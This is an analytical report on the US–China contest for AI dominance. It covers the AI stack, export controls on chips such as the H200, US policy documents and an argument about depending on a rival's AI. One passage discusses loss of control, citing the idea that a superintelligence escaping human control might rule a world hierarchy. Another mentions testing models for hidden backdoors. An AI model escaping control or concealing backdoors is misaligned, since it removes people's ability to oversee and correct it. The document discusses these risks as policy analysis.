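# The US–China race for AI dominance and the argument against depending on a rival's AI

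## What the contest is about and the argument in five steps

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence. Since 2025 the US government's declared aim has been "global AI dominance" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A country has AI dominance if its AI is the most capable and most widely used in the world and it sets the technical standards.

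Supporters defend the aim on military and economic grounds, and also on grounds of dependence, meaning reliance on an AI system that would be hard to replace or do without. They argue that people and states will come to depend on AI whatever any one government does, and that depending on a rival power's systems is worse than depending on one's own. How far this is true depends partly on what an AI service consists of, because the United States and China are strong in different parts of it.

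### The layers of the AI stack

A chatbot depends on a long chain of industries called the AI stack. Its answers come from a model, a program whose behaviour rests on billions of learned numbers. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity. Making the chips requires minerals, machines and design software from several continents. The chips and data centres supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models.

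Debate in Washington is mostly about chips, cloud computing and models. The research firm Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that focusing on these three layers makes the United States look stronger than it is, and counts eight layers instead.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials, magnets, batteries | Inputs for chips, robots and other devices | China, strongly enough to choke off supply |
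| Energy | Power for data centres | China; elsewhere power is the main limit on new data centres |
| Semiconductors | Chips for training and running models | The US in advanced AI chips, with help from allies |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data centres that rent out compute | The US |
| AI models | Prediction, reasoning, automation | The US in the most capable models; China in cheap ones that anyone can download |
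| Connectivity | Mobile networks, undersea cables | China has a foothold in wireless equipment |
| Connected devices | Phones, computers, drones, robots | China |
| Applications and services | The software people actually use | Contested; China's government wants AI applications, agents and devices to reach 70% penetration across its economy by 2027 |

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones on data centres. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, according to estimates that Luong (2026) cites in *Two Loops*. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, in which case the four American companies would still have spent more than three times as much.

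The American position in chips depends on other countries. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, lists the suppliers in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chip manufacturer, and its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Two American firms and one German firm hold 85% of the market for chip-design software. Rhodium Group concludes that China is the only country with a credible path to supplying most of the stack by itself. The United States leads as the head of a coalition, so it needs the consent of the Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese governments to keep its lead.

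### Hosted services, open-weight models and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Some developers keep them secret and offer the model only as a hosted service. With ChatGPT, for example, the user's question goes to computers controlled by OpenAI, its American developer, which send back the answer. The supplier can change the model overnight or stop serving a customer. Anthropic, another American developer, shut off its model Fable 5 for every user days after launching it in 2026.

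An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines, adapt to a narrow job and keep using even if the developer later objects. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data, but most "open" models do not. The USCC glossary lists DeepSeek V4 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples and puts China in the lead for open-weight models. Downloading a model removes the danger of being cut off from that version, but it doesn't change what the developer trained into the weights, so a ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers may still have reason to check how it answers.

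Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their low price. In January 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave China's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same overall score. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. By the time Luong reported those prices, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

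Distillation helps a developer that is behind catch up. The developer puts a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student acquires similar abilities with far less compute, though it usually remains weaker than the teacher. The technique itself is ordinary and dates from 2006, but American companies object to its use on their models without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts and proxy services. If they are right, anybody who can query a hosted American model often enough can gain part of its advantage.

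### From China's 2017 plan to American "dominance"

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to develop AI in three stages. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage in it. They also acknowledged weaknesses, including in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

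The United States then applied pressure on high-end chips through export controls, which require a company to obtain a licence before it supplies listed technology to certain countries or buyers. The press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the controls of 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. Suppliers to Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below faced a "presumption of denial" when they applied for a licence, while officials would decide case by case on supplies to factories owned by multinational companies. The rules also covered certain foreign-made goods and the help that Americans could give Chinese chip plants. Officials justified the controls by pointing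 to weapons, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and did not mention that other countries might come to depend on Chinese AI.

Two years later, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed a much larger goal. Its first key recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. They wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top defence-priority rating for the supplies those companies need. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report. They also worried about dependence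 on China, though in trade generally, and wrote that China's industrial strategy, which covers AI among other sectors, was meant to "increase every other country's dependence on it".

By then, both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. President Biden said in his farewell address of January 2025 that America, not China, "must lead the world on the development of AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes that line alongside similar ones from the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. Under President Trump, the administration began to speak of dominance rather than leadership, and it put "Winning the Race" into the title of its AI Action Plan of 2025, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Its actions have been less consistent than its language, since it has also allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China under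 certain conditions.

### What "race" can mean

People who talk about an AI race may mean different contests, and a country could win one and lose another.

Some see the race as a contest to be first to reach either AGI or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They reason that AI systems good enough at AI research would help build their successors faster, so a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to overcome all rivals. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but also cite doubters, some of whom expect espionage to make any such lead short-lived.

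Others want to keep a lead indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI was reportedly read by some US policymakers, wanted America to have a "healthy lead", partly so that it could give some of it up by slowing down for safety work when AI development became dangerous.

The contest can also be over whose AI the world uses. Luong contrasts an American bet on ever more capable models with a Chinese bet on putting good, cheap ones everywhere, and warns that the United States could keep a narrow lead in capability while losing both the world's users and the power to set standards. Luong leaves open whether China chose this course or fell back on it because it lacked chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was more definite, telling a House committee that Chinese policymakers are building every layer of the stack but that AGI is not their goal (Chan,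 2026). AGI does seem to be the goal of some Chinese companies. The founder of one, Zhipu AI, reaffirmed that goal in a memo to employees in July 2026.

If the two governments want different things, the word "race" may be misleading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the objection that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

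Share of use matters most to the argument about dependence. A hospital or ministry comes to depend on a system because its staff use it daily and cannot easily stop, and which laboratory reached some threshold first makes little difference to them. Being first would matter if it gave the winner enough power to dictate terms to people who had never used its AI.

### The argument

Set out in order, the case for putting AI dominance first has five steps.

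1. People and states will rely heavily on AI. This is false if AI turns out to be easy to do without, or if societies keep it away from the decisions that matter.
2. Whoever controls an AI system gains influence over those who rely on it, that is, the power to change what they believe, decide or can do. This is false if users can recognise and resist steering, and can change supplier before a cut-off does them harm.
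3. A rival power's influence is worse than influence from home. This is false if a government or company at home has as much reason to abuse its position, and better opportunities.
4. Only leading in AI prevents the rival's influence. This is false if something short of a lead would do, such as open-weight models on a country's own machines, several competing suppliers or an agreement with the rival, or if a lead would not prevent it.
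5. So leading outranks the other aims of AI policy, safety among them. This is false if the pursuit of the lead creates dangers as bad as the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

The third step depends on which country is making the argument. For countries such as Brazil and Kenya, American and Chinese AI are both foreign, so the argument supports, at most, choosing the less dangerous supplier or building their own.

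The fourth step is the hardest to support. To avoid depending on a rival, a country needs an alternative that is good enough, not necessarily the best. An American firm that already uses an American model gains little protection if that model moves from second in the world to first. Supporters of dominance reply that AI is also a source of military and cyber power. A country with far stronger AI could coerce people who had never used its products, and a merely adequate domestic model would be no defence. This is a serious reply, but it assumes a large gap in capability that the leading country can use, and it concerns an older worry about the balance of power rather than dependence.

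The fear is that dependence will end in subservience, with a person or state relying on an AI system so deeply that whoever controls the system can direct what they do. The controller need not be foreign. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, and no lead over China would reduce that danger.

People could also become subservient to an advanced AI that no person or government can direct or stop, a situation usually called loss of control. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". The five steps do not cover this case, because the second assumes that somebody controls the system and the third compares one possible controller with another.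 If nobody controlled it, a system from California would be no safer for Americans than one from Hangzhou. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes this outcome more likely, because developers who fear losing have less time for safety research and more reason to loosen restraints.

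## The US government's case for AI dominance

US officials have never set out the five-step argument in one place. They made parts of it in 2025 in an executive order, an action plan, a speech by the vice president and a national security strategy, and have added to it since. Most of these texts put economic and military reasons first, and the executive order does not mention dependence.

### The order and the Action Plan

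The policy begins with the White House's *Executive Order 14179*, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after he took office. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It contains no argument for why dominance would bring those things. Much of it concerns President Biden's AI policy. Trump had already revoked Biden's main order on AI, and he now told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

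The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. It divides the work into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

America's AI Action Plan calls for cutting federal regulation and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Critics count these measures among the harms of racing. The plan also calls for research into making AI systems more predictable, and acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It describes slow adoption by large organisations, in healthcare for example, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of good models. This implies that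 a country could have the best models and still fall behind in using them.

The infrastructure pillar is mostly about electricity and building permits. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio propose faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, some of which would be on federal land. They also want to keep adversaries' equipment out of American data centres and the networks that serve them.

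Abroad, the plan is to sell American AI to allies, restrict what reaches China and oppose Chinese influence in the bodies that write technical standards. The plan also calls for officials to test frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. This part of the plan gives another reason to be ahead. American models are the most capable, so testing them gives the US early warning of dangerous capabilities that adversaries will probably have later.

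The government's *AI Action Plan* website lists three executive orders that Trump signed on the day of the plan's release. They promote exports of American AI, speed up permits for data centres, and bar federal agencies from using "woke AI", meaning systems the administration considers ideologically biased.

The break with Biden was smaller than the language suggests. Graham Brookie found a good deal of continuity in infrastructure, chip manufacturing and competition for talent, in a set of responses he published that week with Herr and other colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He wrote that the main difference was over governance and guardrails.

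### Size, standards and the benefits of winning

The Action Plan opens by arguing that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. It concludes that the United States and its allies must win this race, as America won the space race.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio do not explain how the size of an AI ecosystem leads to standards, but the steps are easy enough to guess. An AI ecosystem is presumably the companies, chips, models, programmers and customers that work together. Programmers write software for the chips and models that most of their customers already have. Later programmers do the same because tools and trained staff are easier to find. After a few years switching is expensive, and those chips and models have become a standard without anyone formally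 adopting them. Governments also negotiate formal standards in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, where a country with a large industry has more engineers to send and more proposals to make.

It is plausible that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, but size isn't the only way to set them. The European Union has a much smaller technology industry than the United States, yet American technology companies follow its privacy rules. It is also unclear whose AI ecosystem is the largest, because the United States leads in data centres and China leads in open-weight models. America's AI Action Plan says that open-weight models could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

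The benefits the plan promises include new drugs, new materials, better education and even the reading of ancient scrolls, and they depend little on beating China. An American patient benefits from a new drug whether or not Chinese laboratories discover more of them. These benefits are reasons to have good AI and use it widely, even if China has good AI too. Military strength is different, because the value of a weapon depends on what the other side has. Countries also compete to supply AI abroad, since a ministry that uses one country's systems usually does not use another's. The case for winning, rather than just doing well, therefore has to rest mainly on military strength and foreign supply.

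In its passage on exports, the plan argues that if the United States fails to meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will turn to its rivals. It says that spreading American AI will prevent those rivals from making America's allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". The plan addresses Americans' own use of Chinese AI mostly in proposals to test Chinese models for censorship, propaganda and hidden backdoors.

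When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Rubio said that winning was "non-negotiable" and described a wider goal of ensuring that the world "continues to run on American technology".

### Vance's warning in Paris

The government had made its clearest statement about dependence on a rival five months earlier, on 11 February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke to governments and technology companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, lists four priorities from the speech: American AI as the world's gold standard, light regulation, no ideological bias, and growth that favours workers. Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press,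 2025). Supporters took the speech as an attack on European regulation, and the R Street Institute welcomed it as one in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

Vance also accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, capture foreign data and spread propaganda in other countries, and he promised to block such efforts. He reminded countries that might buy from these regimes of the cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment already on the market. He warned that such a partnership would chain a country to an authoritarian master that meant to get into its information infrastructure and take it over.

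Vance presented subservience as the likely result of a bad purchase. A state in that position would have lost control of the systems through which its officials communicate and its citizens get their news, which is far more serious than a supplier raising its prices.

Vance's warning combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an AI supplier can get this kind of hold over a country, and the second is that an authoritarian supplier would use it but an American one would not. Any supplier could get into a network by offering a good price and then stay there, so the two would have to differ in what they do afterwards. Vance was also asking the same governments to build on American AI. According to the extracts in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he told them that the United States had every component of the AI stack, and gave chip design, algorithms and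 applications as examples. But America relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the most advanced chips.

### Dependence as a danger and as leverage

Nine months after the Paris speech, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) listed five core foreign policy interests. Four are about regions of the world. The fifth is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward".

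The strategy cites Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, for the principle that the country must "never be dependent on any outside power" for core components of its defence or economy. Read literally, that excludes reliance on the Netherlands and Taiwan as well as on China. The strategy says other countries should choose between an American-led world of sovereign states and "a parallel one" in which distant countries influence them. It also says American products do not come with the same kind of strings as other countries' assistance.

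But the same chapter, on the Western Hemisphere, treats other countries' dependence on America as something to use. It calls for sole-source contracts for American companies, especially in agreements with "those countries that depend on us most", because the United States has the most leverage over them. The passage is about trade and infrastructure in general, but it amounts to official agreement with the second step of the argument, that a supplier gains power over customers who rely on it. Peru's government could accept everything Vance said about authoritarian masters and find in this passage a reason to be careful with American AI too.

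In the Atlantic Council experts' responses to the Action Plan, by Brookie and colleagues, Esteban Ponce de León had already suggested that the ultimate advantage might lie in "the ability to build dependent ecosystems" on American AI rather than in having the best single model. Raul Brens Jr. doubted that allies would go along with this. Many countries in Europe and the Indo-Pacific had invested heavily in their own AI rules, Brens wrote, and a message of "buy American, trust American" would probably not convince them.

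The strategy is also in tension with the government's declared policy of global dominance in AI. It rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and says that the country must prevent domination by others. The government could answer that leading a market is different from ruling the buyers. That distinction is fair as long as the leader does not use the buyers' dependence to get its way, but the strategy's passage on sole-source contracts recommends using it that way.

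### Policy in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It also applies the argument about dependence to the government itself, requiring agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces rely. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

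The Pentagon's main AI suppliers are American, so Trump was treating control by a domestic company as a danger too. His remedies were to buy from several suppliers, write protections into contracts, and adapt or build some systems inside the government. None of these requires the United States to lead the world in AI, which counts against the argument's fourth step, that only a lead prevents a supplier's influence. If these measures can protect the Pentagon, they might also protect a foreign ministry, although the Pentagon has money and legal powers that most foreign ministries lack.

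On a trip to Ireland in September, Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, a view that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have publicly backed. Trump acknowledged that some regulation might be needed, without saying which rules he supported, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen". He said he was more worried about losing the lead over China. This is close to the fifth step of the argument, that leading matters more than safety.

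On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The argument depends on distinguishing AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage from better office software, and the new name blurs that distinction. An official who promises to lead the world in "super intelligence" may now mean either.

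Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026), though *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as joint head. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and it is to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The week before, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

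### A race without a finish line

Trey Herr, who also contributed to the responses by Brookie and colleagues, asked what the United States was racing toward and found no answer in the Action Plan. Herr argued that without a clear goal, it will be hard to say when America has won, "or if it's worth what we lose to get there". Herr compared the contest to the naval race between Britain and Germany in the early twentieth century. Both countries built ever larger battleships, on the theory that one great sea battle would decide the economic survival of trading nations. Herr quoted the historian William McNeill, who wrote that new ideas kept costing more than expected, but a country that paused to test them risked giving the other the technical lead. Industry encouraged the competition, which had less and less to do with what national security required.

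In the same collection, Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal write that the AI race has "no common scoreboard". The United States, the European Union and Britain all have plans to win it, but each means something different by winning.

The government's own wording supports Herr. In January 2025 Trump made it policy to "sustain" American dominance, which implies that the United States already had it and only needed to stay ahead. In July the Action Plan described a race to "achieve" dominance, which implies that something was still missing, but the plan does not identify what.

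The space race had a finish line because President Kennedy set one in 1961, when he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. In July 1969, television viewers could see that Americans had done it. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so America won partly by choosing a goal distant enough to give it time to catch up. Winning did not keep the United States from later depending on its rival. When NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, it had no spacecraft of its own that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and it bought seats on Russian capsules until 2020.

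Defenders of the policy can reply that the space race was a bad comparison. Countries also compete for positions that they hold for a time and may lose, such as having the strongest navy or the main reserve currency. These contests have no finish line, but it is usually clear who is ahead. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) fits this view better than the Action Plan does. It is the first document of that name since 1995, according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The strategy treats AI as one of several technologies whose effects on security are still uncertain, and it calls for America to lead in them so that a breakthrough is less likely to take the country by surprise. It mentions artificial general intelligence as a possible source of new opportunities and threats but does not make reaching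 it first a goal. It calls for "clear technological superiority" in submarines and space but only "competitive advantage" in military AI.

Herr's own example supports this reply, because Britain's naval race had no finish line either, yet Britain could measure its lead. From 1889 British governments aimed for a navy as strong as the next two combined, and later for a fixed margin over Germany. Members of Parliament could count the ships and argue about whether the margin was worth the money. The Action Plan sets no such target for AI, but the US government could set one, such as a lead of a certain number of months in capability, or a certain share of allied governments with a good alternative to Chinese systems.

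The reply is good, but it weakens other parts of the government's case. If the contest never ends, "whoever wins AI wins" cannot be right, because whoever is ahead this year may be behind in five years. The downsides never end either, and a country might take risks in a short sprint that it would not accept permanently. The size of the lead America needs also depends on what the lead is for. To keep allies from depending on China, America needs AI that is good and cheap enough for them to choose it, which is much less than dominance, though deterring a war might take more.

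Even in an open-ended contest, the strategy of August 2026 endorses "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas, to deny rivals an advantage while saving American resources for other things. Its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space; they do not include AI. About six weeks later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), even though his summit with President Xi Jinping had made progress.

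## Selling American AI or withholding it

People who agree that America should lead in AI disagree about whether it should sell its best chips to China. One camp wants the whole world, including China, to use American technology, while the other wants to keep the strongest chips away from Chinese companies. They mostly agree about other customers, since almost everyone in Washington would like countries such as Brazil and Kenya to choose American systems. The Trump administration has switched from one camp's position to the other's.

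### The case for selling

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when the Action Plan came out, judged the race by market share. By his measure, America wins if most of the world uses American chips and models, and loses if most of it uses Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models.

Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports put this view into practice. It set a US policy of reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI and told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models and applications for schools or hospitals. The government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, so a country that might have bought everything from Huawei has an American alternative with financing.

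Selling to China itself needs a further argument, which is that Chinese companies' reliance on Nvidia's software holds Huawei back. Most AI programmers use CUDA, a set of tools that works only with Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company that wants to switch to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. While it can buy from Nvidia, it has little reason to switch, and Huawei misses out on the revenue and complaints from demanding customers that it needs to improve. If Washington cuts off the supply, every Chinese AI company has to become Huawei's customer. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made this case for years. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

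The argument also concerns countries outside China. Chinese developers tune their open-weight models, which are already popular abroad, for the chips they have. A Brazilian company that adopts Alibaba's Qwen will probably still buy American hardware to run it if Qwen is tuned for Nvidia's chips, but it may buy Chinese hardware if Qwen is tuned for Huawei's.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter, saying in a July 2025 television interview that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Vance's warning about foreign suppliers would then apply to China, which would have to worry about losing American chips in a crisis. But this only works if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent, and Lutnick's public remark gave it a reason to stop them.

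### The case for withholding

Many members of Congress from both parties and several think tanks oppose selling AI chips to China, and Anthropic also wants tighter controls. Opponents point out that a supplier can switch off a hosted model overnight, but a chip in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years whatever its maker wants, even if America refuses to sell the next generation.

In the meantime, a Chinese laboratory can use the chip to train models and serve them to customers. A ministry or hospital in another country could come to depend on those models. So a sale may increase China's dependence on American chips but also other countries' dependence on Chinese AI.

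Supporters of selling sometimes answer that they would sell only older chips, such as the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hoppers, including the top seven. Developers had kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. If the H200, which came out in March 2024, follows that pattern, it would be useful to a leading laboratory until about 2028.

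The two camps disagree partly about timing. A new chip adds to a laboratory's compute within months, but programmers' habits take years to form or break. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to come before 2030 should therefore worry more about compute, while someone who expects decades of commercial rivalry should worry more about habits. The camps also disagree about how China would respond. If Beijing means to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, sales will not create much lasting dependence. If Chinese officials and companies push hard only when they are short of chips, withholding chips will lead them to build a competing industry.

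### The H200 decision

Washington had tried a compromise before. After the 2022 export controls, Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could legally sell to China, including the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them. The department lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

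In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could ship the much stronger H200 to "approved customers in China" if the US government received 25% of the sales. His decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. The payment is a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia imports them into the United States, pays 25% on them, and ships them on to China. The detour makes legal sense because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

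The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. For chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they should refuse it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The seller had to certify several things:

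- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the exports would not use up factory capacity that they needed.
- Total shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory would test samples before the chips left the country.

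The cap on shipments was meant to protect America's lead in compute. China could have many H200s as long as America had at least twice as many, plus all the Blackwells. But the case for selling depends on whether Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia, which the cap does not address.

The rule was also inconsistent, because officials would still presume refusal if a Chinese company wanted chips for its own data centre abroad. In early 2026, Alibaba could hope for a licence to run H200s in Hangzhou but would probably not get one for a site it owned in Malaysia. It could, however, rent Blackwells in someone else's Malaysian data centre without a licence.

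### Beijing's reluctance to buy

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told a House committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was China's own case-by-case import licensing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August a company might have American permission for as many as 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

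In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's sales of these chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 apiece, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia had booked most of the sales in another period or the stockpile was smaller than reported. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China.

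The Chinese government restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. The US National Security Strategy takes the same principle from Hamilton, and it counts against the plan to get China addicted to that technology. The plan's defenders can argue that Washington undermined it by cutting off the H20 in 2025, which showed Chinese buyers that they couldn't rely on the supply. They may be right, but that would also mean a supplier loses some of its leverage by using it.

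### Licences for nearly 900,000 chips

Two days after Kress spoke, Congress published the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that officials approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had their licences. Together the four account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether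 the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, was more concerned about two obscure firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. He called them suspected smuggling fronts, and New York Times reporters had found their offices empty. It is unclear whether officials approved any sales involving them. Every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low".

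Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and had led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that officials had approved only about one chip in four, and thought the number approved was small for a market of China's size. The records cover only approvals. As of 11 May they listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", so they are better evidence of what Washington was willing to sell than of what China received.

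### Megaspeed, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies can also get American compute without a licence, either by smuggling chips in or by renting chips that stay abroad. American investigators suspect that one company, Megaspeed, has been involved in both.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company, founded in 2023, that rents compute to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The renting was legal, but some of its chips are suspected to have gone on to China. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Singapore has investigated the company for possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips later left the country.

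In November 2026, Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

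The amount of chip smuggling is hard to know because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI estimated it from both ends of the trade. On the export side, its researchers listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100; on this measure an H200 also counts as one.) They reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. Then they increased it to account for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

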